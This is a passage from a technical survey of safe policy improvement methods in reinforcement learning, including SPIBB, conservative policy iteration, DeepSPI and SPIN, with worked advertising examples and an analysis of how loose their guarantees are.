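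Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues penalize the distance between the new policy's actions and the previous policy's, and weaken the penalty as training proceeds. Because a few deployments produce data with limited variety, they also use a teacher that can mark a better action for a recorded situation. This gives the learner information about an action that no deployed policy has tried. The teacher in their experiments was another trained program, so they did not test how well human advice would work.

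*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn from batches of their own attempts. One network learns to imitate the actions in the data, and a Q-function learns from both successes and failures which actions lead to reward. At each step, the robot samples several actions from the imitating network and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This keeps its behavior near the recorded actions while favoring the better ones.

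To get more varied data, Dong and colleagues add a little noise that changes slowly, so the robot drifts slightly off its usual path instead of trembling around it. In simulation, this improved performance at every batch size, but using larger batches helped about as much. A little noise barely changed the success rate during collection, though they caution that some applications may not allow any noise.

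A real robot arm was trained to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting from five demonstrations and making 30 attempts in each of three rounds. Its success rate rose by 30% over the initial policy. Imitating only the successful attempts brought no improvement.

Dong and colleagues do not describe a statistical safety test before a new policy runs, and adding one would be difficult. Importance sampling requires the probability of each action, which is hard to compute when the robot takes the best of several actions sampled from a complex network. The robot could instead try the new policy under supervision, but 30 attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate. If that rate is near 50%, a 95% lower confidence bound is about 15 percentage points below the estimate.

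## Keeping to the old policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) also relies on staying close to the data, but it comes with a proof that limits how much worse the new policy can be. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, designed it for a single batch of data recorded under the old policy, which is what "baseline" means in the method's name. It has four steps:

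1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Estimate a model of the environment from the records. For each state and action, the model contains the average reward and how often each next state followed.
3. Wherever a state-action pair has fewer than N records, copy the old policy's probability for that action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest long-run value in the model. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

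Suppose the advertising company distinguishes two states, new visitors and returning visitors, and nobody visits more than twice. It sets N to 50 and has these records from 500 people:

| Visitor | Advertisement | Share under old policy | Records | Clicks | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | 80% | 400 | 40 (10%) | 200 (50%) |
| New | B | 20% | 100 | 8 (8%) | 80 (80%) |
| Returning | A | 90% | 260 | 52 (20%) | – |
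| Returning | B | 10% | 20 | 5 (25%) | – |

Only 20 returning visitors saw B, so SPIBB keeps B's share of returning visitors at 10%, which leaves 90% for A. The predicted click rate is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.205 per return visit. Both advertisements have enough records for new visitors, so SPIBB can choose the better one. Showing A gives an expected 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.205, or about 0.203 clicks, and showing B gives 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.205 = 0.244, so SPIBB shows B to every new visitor.

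An ordinary learner would trust the 20 records and show B to returning visitors as well, expecting 0.28 clicks per person. But if B's true click rate among returning visitors is 10%, there is a 4% chance of five or more clicks in 20 records. At that true rate, if the other estimates are right, the ordinary learner's policy gets 0.16 clicks per person, the old policy 0.202, and SPIBB's policy 0.232. Large problems have many rarely tried actions, so a few will probably look this good by luck.

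### The guarantee and the threshold it requires

HCPI sets data aside because its lower bound applies to one policy chosen without those data. SPIBB's proof instead bounds the errors in the estimated model. If these errors are small, the model's predictions are accurate for every policy that follows the copying rule, including the one the search picks. The search can therefore use all the data, and the method needs no importance weights.

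The guarantee is that the new policy is worse than the old one by more than ζ with probability at most δ:

Pr( ρ(π_new) < ρ(π_old) − ζ ) ≤ δ

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − G

Here V is the largest possible absolute value of the return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. A higher threshold N makes ζ smaller but leaves fewer places where the policy can change.

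Laroche and colleagues' main test problem was a five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. The return is at most 1, so V = 1. At δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 573/√N:

| Threshold N | First term of ζ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 328,000 | 1 |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

The experiments on this grid used thresholds from 5 to 100. The old policy's expected return was 0.4 and returns cannot be negative, so no policy could lose more than 0.4. A guarantee that the loss is below 57 therefore adds no information, and subtracting the predicted gain barely lowers that bound. To limit the loss to 0.1, the company would need tens of millions of records of each action it wanted to use more often. With the thresholds used in practice, the evidence for SPIBB's safety comes from experiments.

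The required N is so large partly because the proof bounds the error in the entire distribution over next states, which makes N grow in proportion to the number of states. N also grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 here. Laroche and colleagues point out that this growth is still much slower than that of importance sampling, which is exponential in the number of steps.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derived tighter bounds. In their version, the number of states appears only inside a logarithm:

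N ≤ [32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] · ln(8|S|²|A|² / δ)

This reduces the requirement from 32.8 million to 18.3 million for the grid, and from about 900 million to 28 million with 1,000 states. The improvement matters most in large problems, but even the reduced requirements are far above the thresholds in use.

SPIBB also makes stronger assumptions than HCPI. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the program must always observe the current state, whereas HCPI works with partial information. The user must know the old policy's action probabilities, and the proof requires that the data were collected by running the old policy.

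For problems with too many states to count, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts, which also include records from similar states at a reduced weight. They combined these with a neural network and tested the result on a simulated helicopter. An ordinary network trained on the same data did worse than the old policy on average. The SPIBB version improved the average at thresholds of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover pseudo-counts.

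### How SPIBB compared with HCPI

On the grid, the best policy had an expected return of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, repeated the experiment 100,000 times, and reported the average performance and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

SPIBB performed better on average than HCPI. HCPI was cautious with small datasets, and with larger ones it did only slightly better than an ordinary learner without safeguards and remained well short of the best policy. In the worst 1% of runs, HCPI was nearly safe. The ordinary learner sometimes produced very bad policies even from large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two records of them.

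A relaxed version of SPIBB, which can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it, did best on both measures. The average of its worst 1% of runs stayed above the old policy's performance, with the original version slightly behind. The relaxed version has no safety proof. It does better partly because the old policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the rarely tried ones are often bad. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the original version did slightly better.

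The comparison is weak evidence about HCPI as Thomas and colleagues designed it. Laroche and colleagues used its t-test version with δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%. They tried values from 0.1 to 1 and chose this one as the best compromise between average performance and safety. Their version also compared several mixtures of a learned policy and the old one on the same test data and returned the mixture with the highest lower bound, which breaks the rule of testing a single candidate. At 95% confidence, HCPI would have changed the policy less often, so it would probably have been safer but improved less. Since SPIBB's thresholds were also far too low for a useful guarantee, the experiment compared two tuned heuristics. The results do suggest that counting records uses data more efficiently than importance sampling when a problem has only 25 fully visible states.

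SPIBB's usefulness also depends on the old policy. In randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, the ordinary learner performed better and was safer, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues still regard a loss of half the gap between the old policy and the best one as good performance. They note that the theorem allows for a loss, but at the threshold they used, N = 10, it allows a loss of any size.

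### Removing the slack is computationally hard

A method from three years earlier needs no slack. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider every model of the environment that is consistent with the data. For each policy, they find the model in which it compares worst with the old policy, then choose the policy for which this worst comparison is best:

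max over π of [ min over models M of ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_old, M) ) ]

The old policy is one of the options and always scores zero, so the chosen policy's score is never negative. If the true environment is among the models, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the old one.

Comparing both policies in the same model makes the method less cautious. Suppose there are two possible models. In one, the old policy would earn 0.20 and the candidate 0.25, and in the other they would earn 0.40 and 0.45. A method that compared the candidate's worst case with the old policy's best case would reject the candidate, because 0.25 is below 0.40. Comparing the policies within each model shows that the candidate would earn 0.05 more in both.

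However, Petrik and colleagues proved that this optimization is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. For a single policy, one can find the worst model by choosing the worst probabilities separately in each state. This does not work for the difference between two policies, because a change in one state can harm both, by amounts that depend on how often each policy reaches that state.

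The problem becomes tractable if the transition probabilities under the old policy are known exactly, because the old policy's performance is then a fixed number and only the new policy's worst case has to be found. The practical approximation assumes this. Laroche and colleagues call the assumption very restrictive, and they left the method out of their comparison partly because its safety test consistently failed in their experiments.

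### Soft thresholds and an error in their proof

With a threshold of 50, SPIBB treats an action with 49 records very differently from one with 50. In 2019, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes proposed Soft-SPIBB, which allows a change anywhere but makes it more expensive where data are scarce. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_old(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about an action and shrinks with the square root of its number of records. In the advertising example, a budget of ε = 0.1 would let B's share rise from 20% to 41% among new visitors and from 10% to 21% among returning ones. The original SPIBB moves the first share all the way to 100% and leaves the second unchanged.

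Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB fails. One of the method's two theorems applies only if the new policy's actions look at least as good as the old policy's in every state, based on the returns recorded under the old policy. The algorithm does not enforce this condition.

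The other theorem drops the condition but assumes that the uncertainty about the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the present one, or about 1.05 times at γ = 0.95. This assumption fails, for example, when one state leads to any of four others with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, the others have about 25 visits each, so the uncertainty about them is twice as large. Collecting more data doesn't help because the ratio stays the same. Two equally likely successor states are enough to violate the assumption when γ is above 0.71. In random test problems, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every state and action.

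Their corrected algorithm enforces the missing condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's loss is at most εV/(1 − γ) if the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent. With V = 1 and γ = 0.95, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. With ε that small, B's share among returning visitors would rise by only half a percentage point. The experiments used ε = 1 or 2 and δ = 1, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

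Scholl and colleagues also tried a version that limits only increases in an action's probability. It performed best on two benchmarks but has no safety proof. Among the methods they compared, those that subtract a penalty from the value of uncertain actions had higher average performance than those that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, but produced good policies less consistently.

### Deferring to an old policy that nobody can write down

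SPIBB needs the exact probabilities behind the old policy's decisions, which a hospital cannot provide for its doctors. The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) does not need them because it recommends an action only at decision points and leaves every other decision to the doctor. A state is a decision point if at least one action has N or more records and an average recorded return at least as high as the state's overall average.

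In the advertising example, this method would also show B to all new visitors. It would leave returning visitors to the old software, because A, the only advertisement with ample data for them, has a click rate of 20%, slightly below the overall 20.4%. It reaches the same policy as SPIBB without using the fact that the old software showed B to 10% of returning visitors.

Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

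[V / (1 − γ)] · √( ln(C/δ) / N )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N records. Rarely visited parts of the environment do not loosen this bound. Even if all 100 pairs in the five-by-five grid were well recorded, limiting the loss to 0.1 would take about 304,000 records per pair, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB's original bound requires. That is still a large amount of data, and no hospital has 304,000 records of one treatment in one narrowly defined condition.

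On a ten-by-ten grid, SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the old policy from the data, and the decision-point method outperformed SPIBB. Sharma and colleagues also used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. For these they used a version for continuous measurements, which pools records from similar patients. With N = 50, this version deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, so a doctor could review its few recommendations individually. It was the only method whose estimated performance exceeded the doctors', but no patients were treated under the new policy. The off-policy estimate also required the doctors' action probabilities, so the method does without them only during training.

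### Getting more from each record

Some problems have known structure that reduces the amount of data needed. On an icy grid, for example, a robot might have the same chance of slipping on every square. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the records of all state-action pairs that are known to share the same probabilities. If a robot has moved up ten times from each of 20 such squares, each square counts as having 200 records. The original safety proof still applies. The user needs to know which probabilities are equal but not what they are.

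In two of the five test problems, a grid and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. A second technique removes actions before using any data. If one action's best possible outcome is worse than another's worst, no optimal policy will use the first. Where it applied, this technique also reduced the data needed by up to a factor of about 100, but it had no effect in three of the problems.

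The drawback of pooling is that one bad estimate affects many states at once. In three problems, some runs did worse than the old policy, and the losses were larger with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold reduced these losses. Engelen and colleagues note that all losses stayed within ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ can be very large. In one problem, where a taxi carries passengers, ζ was about 2,895 at N = 200. When γ is at least 0.9, the first term of their formula at that threshold exceeds the largest possible difference between any two policies.

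### Adding a limit on dangerous states

SPIBB protects only the expected return, and where it copies the old policy, it also copies that policy's dangerous actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield, a rule that forbids certain actions in certain states. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

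The method uses the data to compute an interval for every transition probability, so that all the true probabilities lie within their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. For each action, it then finds the worst probabilities within these intervals and computes the risk of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield forbids actions whose risk exceeds a limit θ. The method removes these actions from the old policy, then runs SPIBB on the remaining ones.

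If every state has at least one action within the limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all permitted actions are truly within it. However, this does not limit the total risk of the resulting policy to θ, because the calculation ignores risks already taken. Suppose θ is 20% and a permitted action has a 5% risk each time but always leaves a safe way out. A policy that takes this action ten times has a total risk of 40%.

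The intervals are also wide when data are scarce. In a problem with 64 states, four actions and three possible next states for each, ten records determine a transition probability only to within 0.69 at δ = 0.1. Often no action meets the limit then, so the method permits the safest available action and others nearly as safe, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments used four problems with 1,000 runs each, and thresholds N between 3 and 7. With small datasets, shielded SPIBB generally performed better than plain SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The difference was greatest in a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, where even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Part of the advantage must come from extra information,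 since plain SPIBB is not given the unsafe states. Shielding also changes SPIBB's guarantee, which is now relative to the shielded version of the old policy. That version may have a lower return than the original.

### Repeating the update with every batch

Suppose the company repeats SPIBB every week, with the current policy as the old policy and only the newest batch as data. The permitted losses then add up, as they do under any test that tolerates a small loss. After K updates, the total loss is at most Kζ with probability at least 1 − Kδ.

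Keeping the total loss small requires a much larger N than keeping the total error probability small. Limiting the total loss to 0.1 over ten updates on the five-by-five grid requires a ζ of 0.01 for each update, which multiplies the required N by 100, to about 3.3 billion. Dividing δ by ten as well increases N by only about 9%.

Discarding old batches can also make mistakes permanent. In the advertising example, the first update stops showing A to new visitors. The next batch then has no records of A for new visitors, so SPIBB copies A's current probability of zero in every later round. The company would never find out if B had looked better only by luck.

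Keeping the old records would help. After the first update, a second group of 500 people would produce about 400 return visits, and B would appear in about 40 of them. Adding the earlier 20 gives 60 records, which passes the threshold of 50. If B's true click rate is 10%, its combined rate would be about 15%, and SPIBB would correctly stop showing B to returning visitors. The original version collects enough records to do this because it keeps showing B at the old rate. Laroche and colleagues suggest that their relaxed version may be less suitable for repeated batches, where it can be useful to keep trying uncertain actions.

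SPIBB's proof doesn't cover the combined data, however, because it assumes that all the data came from the old policy. A similar guarantee may be possible, since in a Markov decision process the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action, not on which policy chose the action. Such a guarantee would need bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, because earlier results affect how many records each action gets.

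One way to stop losses from adding up is to deploy a new policy only if ζ is zero or negative, that is, when the predicted gain G is at least as large as the first term of the formula. This turns the guarantee into a safety test that needs no separate test set. On the grid, confirming a predicted gain of 0.05 would take about 131 million records for every action whose probability the new policy changes.

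## Improving in small steps, and how the guarantees compare

Conservative policy iteration (CPI) may change the old policy in every state, but only by a small amount at a time, whereas SPIBB leaves it unchanged wherever data are scarce. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, designed CPI to fix a weakness of standard policy iteration, which estimates the long-run value of each action under the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest estimate. The switch never lowers performance if the values are exact, but if they are wrong by up to e, the new policy can be worse by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 38e at γ = 0.95.

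### Why a small step is safer than a large one

Suppose every visitor comes twice and the company's software almost always shows advertisement A. Compared with showing A both times, showing B once raises clicks by 0.02 per person, but showing B twice annoys people and lowers clicks by 0.10 per person. The records include a few visitors who saw B once, but none who saw it twice. B therefore looks better than A on either visit, and a learner that relies on the records will show B both times, losing 0.10 clicks per person.

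Now suppose the software shows B with probability α on each visit. A visitor sees B exactly once with probability 2α(1 − α) and twice with probability α², so compared with always showing A, the number of clicks per person changes by

0.02 · 2α(1 − α) − 0.10 · α² = 0.04α − 0.14α².

This is a net gain of 0.0026 at α = 0.1 and a net loss of 0.015 at α = 0.5. The positive term grows in proportion to α and the negative term in proportion to α², so a small enough step always helps here.

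CPI mixes policies in the same way as HCPI. At each step, its updated policy, π_new, follows the new policy π′ with probability α and the current policy π otherwise. This makes a proof of improvement possible. The proof uses the advantage of an action, which is the change in expected return from taking that action once and following the current policy afterwards. Let A be the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose, over the states that the current policy visits. Let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any single state. Write ρ_μ(π) for a policy's expected return when trajectories start from a chosen distribution of states μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

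ρ_μ(π_new) − ρ_μ(π) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] · [A − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

Until the mixed policy takes its first action from π′, it visits the same states as the current policy, and A correctly predicts the benefit of that action. Afterwards it may reach unfamiliar states, where π′ could do badly. The second term penalizes this risk. The table shows the bound for γ = 0.95, A = 0.1 and M = 1, the largest possible value.

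| Share of the new policy, α | Gain term | Penalty | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0174 | −0.0074 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | −36 |

Doubling a small α doubles the gain term but almost quadruples the penalty. Kakade and Langford recommend α = (1 − γ)A/4, which guarantees a gain of at least A²/8. Here that means mixing in 0.125% of the new policy for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. Even if A stayed at 0.1, guaranteeing a rise from 0.32 to 0.60 would take 224 such updates. The actual gains may be much larger, but the guarantee can't be raised without further assumptions because, according to Kakade and Langford, a two-state problem can attain the bound for every α.

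### What CPI promises and what it costs

The user chooses an accuracy ε and an error level δ. CPI then repeats four steps:

1. Find a new policy whose average advantage is within ε of the highest possible.
2. Estimate that advantage to within ε/3 from fresh trajectories.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and keep the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in the new policy, with α based on the estimate minus ε/3, and return to step 1.

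If the estimates are accurate, every policy that reaches step 4 has a true advantage of at least ε/3, so each update raises ρ_μ by at least ε²/72. Since ρ_μ cannot exceed 1, there are at most 72/ε² updates. The proof divides δ among that many estimates, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every update in the run is an improvement.

The trajectories have to start from μ, which should cover states that a good policy would visit even if the current one rarely does. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With n = 50 in their formula for the chain's length, a policy that picks actions at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps on average to get from one end to the goal. If some trajectories start near the goal, the learner finds it quickly. A simulator can start a trajectory in any state, but the advertising company can't choose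 which state a visitor starts in.

The guarantee also applies to trajectories that start from μ, so performance from the real starting states can fall. The owner can avoid this by using the real starting states as μ, but then CPI may stop far from the best policy. Each trajectory for step 2 also includes one action chosen uniformly at random. This matters little in a simulator, but a random action could harm a patient.

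Thomas and colleagues tried CPI on their simplified four-by-four grid. CPI needed more than the 1,400 trajectories their plots cover to make a single guaranteed change to the policy. Thomas adds that his own methods needed fewer than that to get close to the best policy.

He also calls the comparison unfair to CPI. Kakade and Langford gave the amount of data only up to a constant factor, to show how it grows with the difficulty of the problem, and did not intend it for practical use. The constants are large. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality in their proof requires about 1.4 million trajectories for each estimate in step 2. (The printed proof gives half as many because of an error in an exponent.) The advertising company would need more than a year to record that many.

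In return, CPI guarantees that, with high probability, it will improve the current policy if that policy is far enough from optimal. The owner can also calculate in advance how much data the whole run could need. HCPI offers neither guarantee and may return "No Solution Found" indefinitely, even if the initial policy is poor. Thomas says CPI's guarantee made it the foundation of research on PAC (probably approximately correct) reinforcement learning, which seeks methods that reach a nearly optimal policy within a known amount of data.

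CPI's guarantee of progress requires a lot of data because CPI fixes the sample size before collecting any. The sample must be large enough for the noisiest returns and the smallest advantage CPI is supposed to detect. HCPI bases its decision on the data collected, so it can accept a large improvement quickly if the weighted returns vary little.

How close CPI gets to the best policy depends on ε and on μ. When it stops, performance from the real starting states is below the best possible by at most

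[2ε/(1 − γ)] · (mismatch),

where the mismatch is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the final policy does when it starts from μ. This ratio is at least 1. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound is therefore at least 4, which excludes nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the gap to 0.1 requires ε to be 0.0025 or less, and each estimate would then take about 3.7 billion trajectories.

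### Larger steps and weaker guarantees

*Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) developed this approach further. At each step, the method chooses the next policy to maximize a lower bound on the improvement, and stops when it cannot find an improving policy. The paper proposed two versions, which differ in how the next policy relates to the one that looks best under the estimated values, and tested them on chains of states and on Blackjack.

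Bounds of this kind also exist for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the numbers that determine a policy's action probabilities. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) describes an early bound that contains terms nobody can compute in practice, so its developers worked out a usable version only for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution. The paper also says that trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a widely used method based on the same ideas, is very efficient but "cannot be considered safe".

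TRPO limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. Its theory guarantees improvement if the algorithm heavily penalizes the largest divergence in any state. That penalty would make the steps tiny, so the practical algorithm caps the average divergence over sampled states instead. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which produced the candidates for the simulated car, is a simpler method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage. Both methods usually prevent drastic changes, but neither checks whether a particular update improved the policy.

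Kakade and Langford show that an average estimation error below ε/2 over the states the current policy visits is enough for CPI's guarantee, and step 2 measures the new policy's advantage directly. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object that the guarantees for CPI and TRPO require accurate values for every action in every state, which is unrealistic when a neural network estimates them. This objection is too strong for CPI, but it does apply to methods that rely on a network's estimates without measuring the new policy's advantage.

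Eshwar and colleagues propose constraining the learner's value estimates rather than the size of its policy steps. Each new estimate must be at least as high as the previous one everywhere, and no higher than one step of reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Estimates that meet these conditions never exceed the policy's true values. If all rewards are nonnegative, the learner can start from an estimate of zero.

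The floor on performance never falls, but performance itself can. For example, a policy's performance might drop from 0.60 to 0.50 while its floor rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Keeping performance at 0.60 or above would require a different guarantee. The proof requires the conditions to hold exactly in every state, whereas the practical version only penalizes violations. Its estimates still stayed below the true values in tests on inventory control and two pole-balancing problems.

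### DeepSPI

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies small steps to programs that learn from images. These programs compress each image into a short internal description, and may also learn a world model that predicts rewards and the next description. A large policy change can take the program to situations where the model has little data, or make an old description inadequate.

They demonstrate the second problem in a small maze with two corridors, where the program usually enters the upper corridor and occasionally the lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns one point. Moving up earns a bonus in the upper corridor but causes a far larger loss in the lower one. Under a policy that always moves right, the two end cells have equal value, so the program may learn the same description for both. It then can't collect the bonus in one without risking the loss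 in the other. PPO merged the cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while the new method, DeepSPI, kept them apart and reached about 8.

One theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. Each update must keep the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. If the advantages are exact and each update chooses, within this limit, the policy with the highest average advantage, performance never falls and approaches the best possible.

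Another theorem covers policies learned with a world model. The true gain is at least the gain that the model predicts, minus a modeling error of

L · (e_R/γ + K e_P) · [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)].

Here L is the average episode length, e_R and e_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states under the current policy, and D is the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities. K measures how sharply predicted long-run rewards can differ between similar descriptions. The theorem requires γ above 1/2, episodes that eventually end, a model that makes similar predictions for similar descriptions, and a method of describing images that stays fixed during the update.

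The model needs to be accurate only on average in the situations that the current policy visits, whereas SPIBB needs enough records of each state-action pair where it changes the policy. But the bound is loose for long episodes. Suppose γ = 0.99, episodes average 1,000 steps, D is 1.005, and the model predicts next states perfectly but has an average error of 0.001 in its rewards. The modeling error is about 300, even though the discounted return can't exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The theorem uses the true average errors, which the user has to estimate. Delgrange and colleagues give a separate version that allows for sampling error.

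The theorem also requires D to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, this means no action may become more than about 1% more likely in one update, whereas PPO commonly allows 10% or 20%. Like PPO, the practical algorithm discourages larger changes but does not strictly prevent them, and the experiments used the default settings of a standard PPO program. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the individual updates in those experiments.

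Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games. To make the games less predictable, they repeated the program's previous action with probability 0.3 and added idle frames at the start. Each update used 1,024 steps of new play, eight from each of 128 copies of the game. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and than a version of PPO that learned a world model without restricting how the model's training could change the policy. It also predicted the next state more accurately.

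These results show that restricting updates doesn't have to reduce performance. They are weaker evidence of safety, because overall scores and prediction errors don't show how often an update made the policy worse. A separate version trained its policy entirely on trajectories generated by the model and made progress in several games. This suggests that the model was accurate enough in those games to guide some improvements.

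### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the guarantees as the methods' developers state them, leaving out the approximate versions that use a t-test or BCa.

| Method | What it guarantees | Per update or run-wide | Slack allowed | Main assumptions | Old data | Progress promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCPI | Accepts a policy below ρ₋ with probability at most δ | One update | None below ρ₋ | Independent trajectories, stable environment, known action probabilities | Splits one batch; uses the test set once | No |
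| Daedalus | Same limit for each new policy | Per update; over k updates, at most kδ | None below ρ₋ | As for HCPI | Keeps training data; empties the test set when a policy joins the list | No |
| Daedalus2 | Same limit, proven only up to the first change | Per update | None below ρ₋ | As for HCPI; later updates also assume that bias from old test data is small | Keeps everything | No |
| Tests with an error budget | Ever accepts a bad policy with probability at most δ | Run-wide | None, unless the owner permits a loss | Every test is valid given all earlier results | Needs fresh test data, or stricter tests that allow for reuse | No; later tests become stricter |
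| SPIBB | New policy is at most ζ worse than the old one, with probability at least 1 − δ | One update | ζ | Finite, fully visible states; known old policy that collected the data | Uses the whole batch for learning; proof does not cover pooled batches | No |
| CPI | Every update improves performance from μ, with probability at least 1 − δ | Run-wide | None | Fully visible states, trajectories that start from μ, a way to find nearly the best new policy | Collects fresh data for each estimate | Yes, until the remaining average advantage is small |

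The choice depends partly on how long the owner will rely on the guarantee. A manager who reviews one proposed change can use HCPI at δ = 0.05, but a company that lets the software update itself every week needs an error budget that covers all the updates. With SPIBB, the company would also have to limit the total loss across updates, because the slack in the guarantee allows some loss each time.

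The available data may rule out some methods. HCPI and its successors suit short trajectories with logged action probabilities, such as the advertising company's, even if the software has only partial information about a visitor. With longer trajectories, SPIBB avoids extreme importance weights, but it needs a complete list of states. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) found that guarantees like SPIBB's become useful only with huge amounts of data. CPI is most plausible with a fast simulator that can start trajectories anywhere and produce millions of them.

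Only CPI guarantees progress, and many owners can do without that guarantee. If the advertising company's candidate fails the test, the old software keeps earning clicks while more data arrive. The guarantee matters more to an owner who has to pay for every trajectory and decide beforehand whether the expense is worthwhile. CPI provides a figure for how much data a successful update will take, which HCPI does not, but it is usually far more data than the owner can afford.

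## When a passed test no longer protects

The advertising company can choose a suitable method, follow it exactly, and still install a worse policy. Every guarantee in the table depends on assumptions about the visitors, the reward and the logs, and the safety test usually does not detect a false assumption.

### Conditions that change on their own

Suppose the baseline is 0.32. Over ten weeks, visitors tire of advertisement B, and its average return falls by 0.02 a week, from 0.45 to 0.27. Its average over the whole period is 0.36, so with enough data, a policy that always shows B will pass the test. In the eleventh week, that policy will earn about 0.25, which is below the baseline. Recording more visitors per week would not have helped, because it would only have made the estimate of past returns more precise.

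Using only recent records reduces the error. B averaged 0.28 in the last two weeks, so the policy would fail the test. But two weeks contain only a fifth of the data, so the margin between the estimate and its lower bound is about 2.2 times as wide. The company also has to guess how far back to look.

In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) forecast performance instead. Their method, SPIN, aims to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the policy it returns will perform no worse than the existing one in a chosen future episode.

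No method can do this if conditions change arbitrarily. It isn't even enough that the environment's probabilities and rewards change only slightly between episodes. Chandak and colleagues show that a policy's expected return can then still change in each episode by up to

γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

Here R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, ε_P limits the total change in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, and ε_R limits the change in the expected reward. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, the expected return can change by at most 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes the limit no longer rules out any possible return. Chandak and colleagues construct an example in which the change equals the limit.

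One approach assumes that each policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of simpler curves such as sine waves. Individual episodes may deviate from this curve by independent noise. A test that assumes stable conditions is the special case in which the curve is a horizontal line.

SPIN then works as follows:

1. Divide the trajectories into a training set and a test set.
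2. For any policy under consideration, compute the per-decision importance-weighted return of each recorded episode. This estimates what the policy would have earned in that episode.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates by least squares and extend it to the future episode.
4. Measure the forecast's uncertainty with a "wild bootstrap". Flip the sign of each episode's deviation from the fitted curve with probability one half, add the deviations back to the curve, and fit it again. Many repetitions show how far a forecast can be off by chance.
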